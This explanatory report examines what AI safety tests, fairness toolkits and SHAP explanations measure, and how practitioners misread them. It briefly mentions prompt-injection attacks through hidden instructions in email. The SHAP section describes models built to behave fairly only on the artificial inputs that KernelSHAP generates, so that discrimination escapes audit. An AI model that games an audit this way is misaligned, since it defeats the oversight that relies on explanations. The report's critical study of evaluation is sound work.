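# What AI safety tests measure and what deployers take them to show

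## What a safety test measures and who reads the result

Safety testing means running an AI system on chosen tasks, or deliberately attacking it, to learn whether and how it does harm. Companies now safety-test AI agents, which are language models that take actions through tools such as email, databases or a web browser. A deployer (an organization that puts an AI system into use, whether it built the system or bought it) can draw on fairness metrics, explanations of single decisions, evaluation scores, reports from people who tried to break the system, and certificates from outside bodies. Since 2019, researchers have studied the practitioners who produce and read these outputs in their jobs building, testing, buying or governing AI systems. The researchers have repeatedly found that practitioners read more into an output than the tool behind it measures.

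A software vendor might write on its website that its agent "has been safety tested." Many different facts could make that claim true. An engineer may have typed twenty hostile questions into the agent the afternoon before launch. The company that trained the underlying language model may have run a public benchmark on it, with no tools attached. A security firm may have spent two weeks on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm, and found nine ways to extract data, seven of which the vendor closed. An auditor may have confirmed that the vendor has a written testing procedure without ever running the agent. The vendor may have replaced the model since the tests, or the testers may have looked only for offensive language. The claim also doesn't include a result, so it could be true of an agent that failed every test.

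### The four parts of a measurement

To sort these cases, a reader needs four terms: construct, measurement, metric and criterion. People in the field often confuse them, but *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), an interview study of people who evaluate products built on language models, distinguishes them. A construct is the quality someone wants to know about, such as fairness or safety. Nobody can observe a construct directly, so the tester needs a measurement, a procedure that turns it into data, such as user ratings, expert judgment or an automated scoring program. A metric is a measurement that yields a number, so an expert's written opinion is a measurement but not a metric. The criterion is the level of the metric that counts as good enough. In the paper's example, the construct is accuracy, the metric is the F1 score and the criterion is "F1 above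 0.95". The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that combines the share of a system's alarms that were right with the share of true cases it caught.

An online shop, for example, has an agent that answers customers' questions and can look up orders. The construct is "does not leak customer data". The measurement consists of 500 scripted requests and a rule for marking the replies. In each request, a tester posing as one customer asks for information about another. The metric is the leak rate, the share of the 500 replies that give data away. The criterion is a limit of 1%. The agent leaks data in four replies, a rate of 0.8%, so it passes.

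Someone had to make a choice at each of these points. They had to decide whether confirming that a person has an account counts as a leak, and whether copying an address into a log that a supplier can read does. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, treat the definition as a separate stage before the test is built, partly so that people who are not engineers can argue about it. The script consists of single direct requests, so it doesn't cover an attacker who works up to the question over ten messages, or an instruction hidden in an incoming email. The leak rate counts a leaked delivery date the same as a leaked bank account number. Choosing a limit of 1% over 0.1% is a judgment about how much harm is tolerable, which mathematics can't settle. The result also depends on chance. Four leaks in 500 tries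 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 2%, and the upper end of that range is twice the limit.

The leak rate also differs from the rate at which customers will suffer leaks, because most customers never make such a request. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks (standard test sets with a scoring rule), proposes multiplying the failure rate in the test by the share of real queries that are of the tested kind. If one conversation in a thousand contains a request like those in the script, the shop should expect 0.008 × 0.001, or eight leaks per million conversations. This correction can change a comparison considerably. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused test requests at similar rates for self-harm (97.8%) and for hate or toxicity (95.1%). But users make the second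 kind of request more often, so the estimated frequency of a harmful answer is roughly six times higher for hate or toxicity. Such estimates hold only as far as the scripted requests resemble the real ones.

### Construct validity

Whether the 0.8% is evidence about leaking depends on the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures what its users say it measures. The idea comes from the social sciences, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied it to computing systems. One of the paper's examples is software that selects US patients for extra care programs. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest care needs and used the cost of care as a proxy. But a patient with poor access to doctors runs up lower costs than an equally sick patient with good access, so a model could predict costs perfectly and still get needs wrong. When Obermeyer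 and colleagues analyzed one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black and white patients with the same predicted costs were not in comparable health.

Validity differs from reliability, which is whether the same input gives the same output. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher whose score from a statistical model of teacher effectiveness went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. A measure that varies this much is of little use, but consistency alone is little evidence of validity. The shop's test could return 0.8% every day for a month and still miss the attacks that matter.

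Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects. The right-hand column below applies each of them to the leak test.

| Aspect | General question | For the leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the result look plausible? | Would an engineer who knows the agent well believe 0.8%? |
| Content | Does the test cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do the requests include hidden instructions, attachments and logs? |
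| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | Do outside attackers find leaks about as often as the script does? |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up some other quality by mistake? | Is the rate low only because the agent fails at most look-ups? |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that the test did not use? | Do versions with lower rates draw fewer privacy complaints? |
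| Hypothesis | Does it bear out what people have good reason to expect? | Does the rate rise when the agent can open more records? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Do staff stop checking replies once the agent has passed? |

Few tests will do well on all seven, and Jacobs and Wallach stress that validity is a matter of degree and must be argued for. Wallach and colleagues hold that evaluators must re-examine validity whenever they use a test in a new context, so a leak test that worked well for a shoe shop would need new scrutiny in a clinic.

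Some well-known safety tests have fared badly under this kind of examination. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examines whether any of the test sets that HELM Safety averages into its published safety score measures a single quality, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. On three of the four candidates, almost every model passed almost every item, so the scores barely separated one model from another. The fourth, HarmBench, left 398 items to analyse: 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests set in a longer scenario and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. If one tendency drove all the answers, a statistical model with a single ability score per AI model should predict unseen answers about as well as one with several. Across 81 AI models, the best single-ability version did worse, with a prediction error of 0.322 against 0.258 for a version with a separate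 ability for each type of request. Two models with equal HarmBench scores may therefore differ a good deal, with one stricter about copyright and laxer about weapons than the other.

The choice of metric can also make results misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four agent-safety benchmarks. On R-Judge, which asks models to judge records of agents' behavior, a dummy rule that always answers "unsafe" beat five of the tested systems. The F1 score makes this possible. If half the records are unsafe, half of the rule's alarms are correct and it misses no unsafe record, so it scores 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, even though it cannot tell safe from unsafe. Benchmarks outside safety have similar weaknesses. Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmark articles, summarized in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), found that many definitions of the thing measured were contested or unclear, and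 that in 27% of cases the benchmark's makers had chosen material at least partly for convenience.

### From the engineer to the public

The engineer who ran the shop's test has the full record, including the version of the agent, the date, the script and the four bad replies, and wants to know which part of the system to fix. The product manager wants to know whether the launch can go ahead, and probably receives one line, "leak test passed, 0.8% against a limit of 1%". That line omits the attacks nobody tried, the margin of error and what the four leaks contained. Some of this loss is deliberate. One data scientist told van der Maden and colleagues that the team had picked the F1 score because it was the easiest way to have one number.

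The vendor may shorten the line again on its sales page, to "tested for data protection". This leaves out the metric, the criterion and most of the test's scope, which is the system version, tasks, conditions and harms it covered. A buyer wants to know whether the agent will leak the buyer's own data through the buyer's own tools, but the vendor's test may have involved neither. Members of the public want to know whether they can safely give the agent their address, and the claim, if it reaches them at all, has been reduced to the word "safe".

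This path is a composite, and the evidence for its steps is uneven. It is strongest at the start, where the benchmarks themselves often lack qualifications. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed specify which risks they cover. They found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, and 68% rely on single exchanges with the model. They also object to describing resistance to particular prompts as safety in general. *Safety, or Just Capability?* recommends tying each claim to its actors, targets, model snapshots and populations, which are much the same details that the shop's manager never saw.

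Some readers are cautious about benchmark results. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the US who had used benchmarks at work or had decided against them. Academic researchers tended to accept a higher score as progress. The eleven participants in product and policy work were warier. They could reject a model because of a poor score, but did not consider a good score enough to justify release. One reported getting "very nervous" when colleagues called a system launchable because of a benchmark result. However, Hardy and colleagues recruited partly for recognized expertise, and a purchasing officer with no background in AI may well read the same score differently.

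### What studies of practitioners can establish

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) is the broadest survey of how practitioners handle such results. "Responsible AI" is the industry's term for work on fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related concerns. The survey covers 161 empirical studies from 2019 to August 2025.

Deng and colleagues report that before 2022 few study participants knew the open-source toolkits, which are packaged software that computes metrics or explanations for an AI system. Since 2023, researchers have found practitioners using the toolkits in daily work and adapting them to their own products. But people still misread the results. Studies from 2020 through 2025 describe some who trust charts they do not fully understand, and others who run every fairness metric in a toolkit and then pick which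 ones to use to justify the model.

Two counts in the review suggest why. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that practitioners, even those whose job is responsible AI, often lack the expertise or training for it. In several of these studies, technical staff had no training in conveying a fairness audit or an explanation to managers and compliance officers, which is the first handover on the path above. More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than building and shipping products. At least 80 papers must report both problems. Under these conditions, some practitioners fear that their work is becoming a box-checking exercise, a step toward assurance theater, meaning testing or auditing that produces confidence without the evidence to justify it or without the power to change a decision.

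The figure of 120 out of 161 counts papers, and a paper is included whether two of its participants lacked training or all of them did, so it does not show that three quarters of practitioners lacked training. The studies' methods also matter. Interviews feature in 106 of the studies, surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch and question people at work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

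Interviews are good at showing that a problem exists and how it comes about. If a data scientist explains step by step why a chart proves a model fair when it doesn't, the interviewer learns that this misreading occurs and the reasoning behind it. Interviews also reveal pressures that log files don't record, such as a manager who wants one number by Friday. They are much weaker evidence of behavior. Van der Maden and colleagues acknowledge that their own study captures what participants say they do, not what anyone saw them do. People who have misunderstood a score also can't report the mistake when asked, because they don't know they made it. The researcher has to show them the output and ask what they think it means.

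How often misreading occurs is therefore largely unknown. The interview studies averaged 27 participants, and researchers commonly recruit such participants through professional networks rather than at random. Even in a random sample, nine misreadings among 27 people would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 17% to 54%. A usable estimate would need a larger group, for instance of people who buy agents, to read the same test report and answer the same questions about what follows from it.

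The people studied so far also differ somewhat from those who matter for the vendor's sentence. Participants came mainly from the US and Europe, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Deng and colleagues list procurement staff, executives and legal teams among the roles that researchers have seldom studied, so the later steps of the path, from the sales page onward, rest more on inference than the earlier ones. Most of the studies deal with older predictive systems, which score a loan application or flag a transaction, and according to the review, it is unclear whether the findings carry over to generative AI. An agent that reads email and opens customer records differs even more from the systems most of these participants described.

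## Reading the output of a fairness toolkit

Fairness toolkits compare how a model treats different groups of people. Companies and universities built them for predictive systems, such as those that shortlist candidates for a job. Two of the best known are Fairlearn, a community-maintained project that began at Microsoft Research, and AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), from IBM. Both are free packages of code that a programmer adds to a project. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) identified 50 fairness projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, some much better maintained than others. Researchers have watched practitioners use these toolkits, so the evidence of misreading comes from observation as well as self-reports.

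### What the toolkits compute

A toolkit offers metrics and charts for finding differences between groups, and mitigation methods for reducing them. These methods change the training data, the way the model learns, or its finished decisions. To compute a metric, the user supplies a table with one row per person. Each row gives the model's decision, the person's group and, for some metrics, the correct decision. Programmers call the column that records the group, such as sex or ethnicity, the sensitive feature.

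The impact ratio, one of the simplest metrics, is the selection rate of a group the model selects less often divided by that of the group it selects most often. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The usual criterion is the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. Under this rule, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of discrimination. New York City's bias audit law for hiring software also relies on impact ratios.

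The equal opportunity standard requires the model to select the same share of each group's qualified people, so to check it the user has to know who was qualified.

Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a job, and that 50 in each group are qualified. A model produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants selected | 50 | 45 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 45 | 25 |
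| Unqualified applicants selected | 5 | 20 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 90% | 50% |
| Share of unqualified applicants selected | 10% | 40% |

The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.90, which is well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.80. But a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of selection in group A and a 50% chance in group B. The impact ratio doesn't reflect this gap because group B's selection rate includes the 20 unqualified people the model selects. The model makes 90 correct decisions out of 100 for group A and 55 out of 100 for group B, which is little better than chance. A model might behave this way if its training data contained few people from group B.

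The two metrics can also disagree in the opposite direction. If 50 people in group A and only 30 in group B are qualified, a perfect model selects those 80. It satisfies equal opportunity, but its impact ratio is 0.60. To reach 0.80 without rejecting anyone qualified, the employer would have to select ten unqualified people from group B. Whether that would be fairer depends on why fewer people in group B are qualified and how the employer decided who counts as qualified, and a toolkit can't compute either.

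Dozens of other metrics exist. *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (Cannavale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) summarizes work by Majumder and colleagues, who sorted 26 metrics for yes-or-no decisions into seven groups that measure different things. They also pointed out that most fairness criteria are incompatible with one another. A model that passes on one metric will therefore often fail on another, and a single fairness figure in a report depends on which metric someone chose.

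### What the user has to choose

The software accepts almost any table, so the user's choices determine what the result means. Some of these choices are small, such as which group to mark as "privileged" in AIF360. The toolkit divides the other group's selection rate by the privileged group's rate, so marking group B as privileged gives 0.50 / 0.45, or 1.11, from the same data that gave 0.90.

The choice of sensitive feature matters more. A model might select 20 of 50 younger men, 30 of 50 older men, 30 of 50 younger women and 20 of 50 older women. The selection rate is then 50% for men, women, younger people and older people, so the impact ratio is 1.00 for both sex and age. But the model selects 40% of older women and 60% of older men, a ratio of 0.67. Users will find this disparity only if they think to combine the two columns.

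The user also has to supply the correct decisions. In the hiring example, somebody had to label 100 of the 200 applicants as qualified. If the labels come from managers who tended to underrate people in group B, some good candidates will be labeled unqualified, and a model that copies the managers' judgment will look fair by the equal opportunity standard. Health care costs were a poor measure of health needs for much the same reason.

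The number of people in the table also affects how certain these results are. With 100 applicants in each group, the 95% confidence interval for an observed impact ratio of 0.90 runs from about 0.67 to 1.21. The model passed the four-fifths rule on these 200 people, but it might fail on the next 2,000. The evidence for a gap in equal opportunity is stronger, because chance alone would rarely produce a difference as large as 90% against 50%, even with only 50 qualified people in each group.

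### Harms that the metrics leave out

The impact ratio and equal opportunity depend only on who receives which decision. If an employer replaced the model with a lottery that picked half of each group, the impact ratio would be 1.00 and equal opportunity would hold, although half of the qualified applicants in each group would be rejected at random.

*Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2023) lists other harms that these metrics miss. The metrics treat the same decision as equally serious for everyone, though a refused loan may make little difference to one family and cause another to lose its home. They also leave out people who aren't in the data, such as the applicant's children. Mitigation can itself do harm, because some methods equalize a metric by setting a different cut-off score for each group, which amounts to direct discrimination against individuals.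 One participant in the study doubted that a company could publicly admit to altering a model's decisions this way.

A system can also involve harms unrelated to how its decisions are distributed. It may rest on data that invade people's privacy or sort them into offensive categories. Its makers may have underpaid the workers who labeled the data, or used a great deal of energy in training. It may also perform a task that nobody should automate, even if it treats everyone equally. *Harmful Impacts of ML* (2025), which also draws on 30 interviews with developers, found that they shared no standard for which of these harms to worry about or how to respond.

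For the buyer of an agent, a fairness result is evidence about one narrow kind of harm. A good impact ratio for a recruitment agent, for example, has no bearing on whether the agent will send one candidate's medical history to another.

### What practitioners did with the toolkits

*Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (2022) was the first close study of industry practitioners using these tools. The researchers, led by Wesley Deng, had eleven practitioners complete a task while voicing their thoughts. Such think-aloud sessions can expose errors that an interview would miss. The team then ran an anonymous online survey to explore how widely the findings held. It drew 56 respondents, though some questions had only 21 answers.

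Nine of the eleven assumed that sex was the sensitive feature. That may be a reasonable guess for many datasets, but someone who knows the setting might point to disability, income or first language, and a toolkit can't correct the guess. Seven of those nine then tried to fix bias by removing or ignoring sensitive features. But other columns often carry the same information, so a model can discriminate by sex without having a column for it. A hiring model, for example, may still use data on employment gaps, part-time work and membership of a women's football team. If the engineer in the hiring example deleted the group column, the model might still select much the same people, and nobody could make the table that exposes the problem.

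The toolkits also changed the problems that people set out to solve. Seven participants had framed the task as regression, which means predicting a quantity such as a price or a grade. Five of them recast it to suit the toolkits, whose best-known metrics need yes-or-no decisions. This can hide large differences between groups. Suppose a model proposes a starting salary of $70,000 for everyone in group A and $52,000 for everyone in group B. To use the impact ratio, an analyst labels salaries above $50,000 "high" and the rest "low". Both groups then have a "high" rate of 100%, so the impact ratio is 1.00. With the cut-off at $60,000, it would be zero. Recasting does no harm if the company really will make a yes-or-no decision at a known cut-off, but if the cut-off exists only because the software required one, the metric describes a decision that nobody will make.

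Many participants copied example code. Programmers often do this, and it prevents many mistakes, but a fairness example contains someone else's choice of group, favorable outcome and metric. One participant was uneasy until shown a dashboard, a screen that presents results as charts. A dashboard can make a gap between groups easier to see, but the user may still have picked the wrong groups or metric, so feeling reassured by it is a poor guide to whether the model is fair.

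The participants in the think-aloud study did a set task alone, and they might have had more help at work. Balayn and colleagues note that these participants recognized the limits of their knowledge and wanted to consult experts in the relevant field. But most practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' own study did not describe making much effort to reach such experts.

### Checkbox culture

Balayn and colleagues studied whether a toolkit changes how people think about harm. They interviewed 30 practitioners while each worked on a model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Twenty of them already knew Fairlearn or AIF360. The other ten had no practical experience with fairness metrics, so after the first task they took a tutorial on one of the two toolkits and then did a similar task, predicting which people would make heavy use of medical services.

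Twelve of the 30 took the toolkits at face value, running every available fairness metric without considering what each one meant or whether it suited the case. They then declared a model satisfactory when certain metrics, often picked arbitrarily, reached certain values. In the hiring example, someone working this way would see both an impact ratio of 0.90 and a 40-point gap in equal opportunity, and could cite the ratio to justify the model. They could do this honestly if they didn't know how the two metrics differ, because they would have no reason to give more weight to the bad result.

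One participant said that if a toolkit implemented the techniques correctly, "I have faith in it." This confuses the reliability of the software with the validity of the measurement. The code may correctly divide 0.45 by 0.50, but the result doesn't account for the 25 qualified people in group B whom the model rejected. Another participant described fairness at many companies as "just a small checkbox" that people tick without asking questions.

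Participants with more experience of fairness work seemed less likely to take the toolkits at face value. Six of the ten newcomers did so, compared with four of the nine participants with some experience and two of the eleven with the most. The groups are small, and even if experience made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between the newcomers and the most experienced group would arise by chance about 8% of the time. How people had learned also appeared to matter. Half of those who had learned the metrics mainly through code looked at all of them without reflecting on their meaning. All ten who had spent more time with researchers or with colleagues from other disciplines judged their choices by the case in front of them. Even with formal teaching, participants could overlook harms in the interview, as none of the four who had taken ethics courses that introduced toolkits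 raised any.

Part of the difficulty lies in the toolkits' design. Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh compared six open-source toolkits with what practitioners needed, using a focus group, interviews and a survey. Their central question was whether the toolkits were fit for commercial use, and Lee (2021) put it to a Cambridge audience in *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*. In *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, a set of slides on the published paper, Thirunahari lists the gaps Lee and Singh found. The toolkits were hard to learn and gave limited guidance on choosing a metric. They covered only part of model building, adapted poorly to unusual cases and were hard to connect to a company's existing software. Their results also needed "translation" for people without technical training.

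Users complained both of too much information and of complex results made too simple, so a designer can't satisfy them just by adding or removing charts. A full printout of metrics encourages the arbitrary choice of metrics that Balayn and colleagues observed, while a single score hides disagreement between the metrics. Lee and Singh warned that a badly designed toolkit "could engender false confidence in flawed algorithms". Better guidance would presumably help, but Balayn and colleagues found that users did not always heed the warnings already in Fairlearn.

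*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), an analysis of AI ethics toolkits in general, found that they lack guidance on handling power within an organization. An engineer may understand that equal opportunity is the better metric for a hiring model but have a manager who wants to present the impact ratio instead.

### Easier starts and regular use

Defenders of the toolkits can reply that without them there is often no fairness check at all. Balayn and colleagues' results support this. During the first task, the ten newcomers did not think about fairness on their own. After the tutorial, they began to discuss unfair outputs, weigh fairness metrics against each other and against accuracy, and look for remedies, though sometimes superficially. One said that a quick check might turn up something to explore further. One experienced user valued the toolkits as a way to bring business colleagues who can't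 code into the discussion. Another thought their greatest benefit was making practitioners realize how difficult fairness is.

This is good evidence that an introduction to a toolkit can get people started. It's weaker evidence about the software itself, because none of the ten newcomers did the second task without the tutorial. They had also spent up to two hours with an interviewer who kept asking about harm, and they credited this conversation more than the toolkit with making them aware of potential harms. Still, it's an advantage that the toolkit is easy to start using. In the hiring example, a user who had already computed the impact ratio would need only a line or two of extra code to find the gap between 90% and 50%. But this also makes it easy to produce a flattering figure and stop there.

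More recent studies describe fairness testing as a regular part of some people's work. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people in the software industry about what leads them to adopt fairness toolkits. Habit was the strongest predictor of how often people used a toolkit, with a standardized coefficient of 0.54, against 0.16 for their stated intention to use one. A coefficient of zero would mean no relationship once the survey's other factors are taken into account. Intention depended mostly on whether people expected the toolkit to work well. Deng and colleagues, reviewing 161 studies, link habitual use to employer support, but in the survey such support had no statistically significant relationship with use.

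The survey doesn't show that habitual users read the results any better. It measured use with a single question about frequency and didn't test whether respondents could tell one metric from another. People who use a toolkit often will also tend to call it a habit, which partly explains the strong coefficient. The survey also can't show how common regular use is, because the researchers favored respondents who already knew the toolkits. The best sign of more skilled use is still from Balayn and colleagues' interviews, where a smaller share of experienced participants took the results at face value.

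Public code is less encouraging about regular use. Cannavale and colleagues searched GitHub in March 2025 for projects that used any of seven fairness toolkits and found 1,096 candidates. Almost half were academic material or code for reproducing research papers. Only 31 were practical applications of a model, and 20 remained after the team removed duplicates and other unsuitable cases. In these 20, developers mainly used the toolkits to measure fairness. They tended to add the measurements early and seldom changed them afterward. They rarely used mitigation methods, which they usually added late and soon removed.

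Code that nobody edits can still run on every new version of a model, so the finding does not prove that the checks had lapsed. The sample may also be a poor guide to companies' private code. Nine of the 20 projects were last changed in December 2024, and two of those have what looks like a university course number in their names. But a fairness check that stays fixed while the product changes is an obvious risk, because the groups, cut-offs and metrics that suited the first version may not suit the tenth.

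### Questions to ask of a fairness result

Suppose a vendor offers an agent for screening job applications and reports "an impact ratio of 0.90, within the four-fifths rule". A buyer can ask the following questions without knowing the code.

- Which groups did the vendor compare, and who chose them? A good answer names someone who knows the job and the applicants, and covers combinations such as older women.
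- How many people were in each group? A ratio from 40 applicants should carry a wide margin of error, and the vendor should be able to state it.
- What are the error rates for each group? The buyer needs the share of qualified people whom the agent rejected and the share of unqualified people whom it selected. A vendor who can't supply them has probably never established who was qualified.
- Where did the labels for "qualified" come from? Past hiring decisions, later job performance and a fresh review by several assessors have different weaknesses.
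- Which other metrics did the vendor compute, and what were the results? If there were twelve and the report gives one, the buyer should see the other eleven.
- Did the vendor choose the metric and its limit before seeing the results? A dated test plan is better evidence of this than an assurance.
- Did anyone change the task to fit the tool? If the agent ranks candidates or scores them from 1 to 100, the buyer should ask who chose the cut-off that turned the scores into selections, and whether the buyer's own staff will use the same one.
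- Did the vendor apply any mitigation? If so, the buyer should learn whether the agent now applies different cut-offs to different groups, and have a lawyer look at it.
- When did the vendor last run the check, and on which version and whose applicants? The selection rates could change with either.
- Does the ratio cover the whole process or one step of it? An agent might filter the applications, choose whom to contact and then decide who gets an interview. If group B's rate is 0.90 of group A's at each of these three steps, its overall chance of an interview is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.73, of group A's. Each step would pass the four-fifths rule and the agent as a whole would fail it.

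## Reading an explanation of a model's decision

An explanation usually concerns a single decision, such as why a lender's model refused a particular applicant, whereas a fairness metric summarizes a model's decisions about many people. One common technique is feature attribution, which gives each of the model's inputs, or "features", a number for how far it pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a free software package, is among the most widely used tools for this. Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 70%, while the average for all applicants is 20%. SHAP might attribute the 50-point difference to missed payments (+30), existing debt (+25) and a long spell in the same job (−5). It draws these numbers as charts and can average them over many decisions to rank the features by importance.

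### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the applicant's features one at a time, in random order, and noting after each one how the output to expect from the model has changed. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it brings over all possible orders. For a model with d features, the formula is:

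φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit given to feature i, S is a set of other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so the second bracket is the change in that expected output when feature i is added. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. The credits add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction.

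Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, set out the mathematical case for this rule. Only this rule divides the whole gap while giving equal credit to features with equal effects, giving no credit to features with no effect, and making the credits for two games add up to the credits for their sum. But the theorem applies only once someone has defined v, and there are two standard ways to do that.

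### Two correct explanations of one prediction

Suppose a model has two features, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The model outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1. For the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so there is a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

The conditional version of SHAP computes the expected output among real cases that share the known features. Every real case with x2 = 1 also has x1 = 1, so knowing x2 is as useful for predicting the output as knowing x1. The interventional version fixes the known features and fills in the others at random, as if they were unrelated, so knowing x2 doesn't help predict the output.

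| Known features | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only x1 = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only x2 = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

There are only two orders to average over. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25. In the interventional version, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so x1 gets 0.5 and x2 gets 0. Both answers are correct by their own definitions. A user can't tell from the name "SHAP" which version they will get. According to Kumar and colleagues, the paper that introduced SHAP defines the values conditionally, but its general-purpose algorithm, KernelSHAP, effectively computes the interventional kind.

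The difference could matter a good deal in practice. Suppose x1 records whether an applicant lives in a certain district, x2 records whether the applicant belongs to a certain ethnic group, and an output of 1 means refusal. The model then refuses every member of the group and nobody else. An auditor using the conditional version would report that ethnicity accounts for half of the explained difference, while one using the interventional version would report that it accounts for none. Both figures are correct, because the model ignores the ethnicity column, as the interventional figure shows, but ethnicity still carries information about who gets refused, as the conditional figure shows. The result also depends on which features the analysis includes. If the first auditor drops x2, the credit for x1 rises from 0.25 to 0.5, although the model's decisions haven't changed.

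A deployer can't use either version to determine whether the model is safe to deploy. The formula uses the model's outputs and the distribution of its inputs, but not the right answers, so the credits would be the same whether the model was right or wrong about every applicant. A large positive credit is also a poor guide to what an applicant should change. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a person's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, 2, so raising x would lower it, but SHAP still credits x with +2 because the average score is 0.

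A further weakness of the interventional version is that it relies on cases that never occur in reality. To work out what to expect from x2 = 1 alone, the software has to give the model cases with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so that the explanations looked fair, and a vendor could use the same method to hide a model's behavior.

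### What data scientists noticed in the charts

Most SHAP users look at the charts and never work through the formula. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested what users see in those charts. They first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work. They then built those problems into a task for eleven others, also at a large technology company, using 1994 US census data and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

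Five of the eleven participants used SHAP, a post hoc method, which means it produces an explanation afterward for a model that nobody can read directly. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a chart of the curves shows the model itself. Everyone received a printed tutorial. The researchers counted a problem as noticed if the participant's answer showed any confusion, suspicion or wish for more testing.

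| Problem | What the researchers did | Noticed by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Changed the age to 38, the average, for 10% of the high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Put federal workers under three names with the same meaning | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Included two columns that both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Cut weekly working hours into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
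| Outdated data | Asked whether the 1994 model would work well today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model, given explanations of 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

The first four rows are faults in the data, which participants had to spot for themselves. Each of the 11 participants could have found four, but together they found only 11 of a possible 44. They did much better on the question about outdated data, which more or less stated the problem. Although they missed most of the faults, on a scale of 1 to 7 they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 on average, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

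The false ages produced a sharp spike at 38 in the chart of age against income. One participant remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", then decided that the spike made sense. Another ran a separate statistical test on age, found that the result matched SHAP's, concluded that nothing was wrong and gave the top confidence rating. This participant had been more careful than most, but the test used the same corrupted data as the model, so the results were bound to match. Several participants trusted the tools because they were public and popular. Two instead largely gave up on their tool, one because it drew pictures without interpreting them.

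Kaur and colleagues followed this with a survey of 197 people with machine learning experience. About half saw the real charts, and the rest saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the false charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were no more likely to voice suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. Across both groups, 18.3% rated its readiness low and 14.2% neutral, so about two thirds rated it ready to some degree.

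Many relied on past experience with similar accuracy figures. Others made up stories to explain the charts. One approved of the model partly because it gave widowed people a higher chance of a large income, reasoning that they inherit assets. Only 5.6% could accurately describe the score on the chart for a single prediction, and only 1.9% could do so for the score on the chart of overall importance. About half completely misunderstood the scores, often taking them for the model's predictions or the correct answers. People with more machine learning experience tended to give lower deployment ratings, though one with four years' experience saw "no red flags" in a false chart.

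These participants faced no consequences for approving a bad model, and they might have been stricter at work. But explanations also have a social use at work. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies, who described explanations as a way to build trust between data scientists and their colleagues, as well as trust in models. Kumar and colleagues recount a case that Passi and Jackson observed at a company. Managers judged a model useful because some of its most important features matched their business intuition. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded them that models use complex mathematics and don't process data as people do. If managers count expected features in a model's favor but don't count strange ones against it, no list of features could lead them to reject it.

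### Ready-made charts and quick answers

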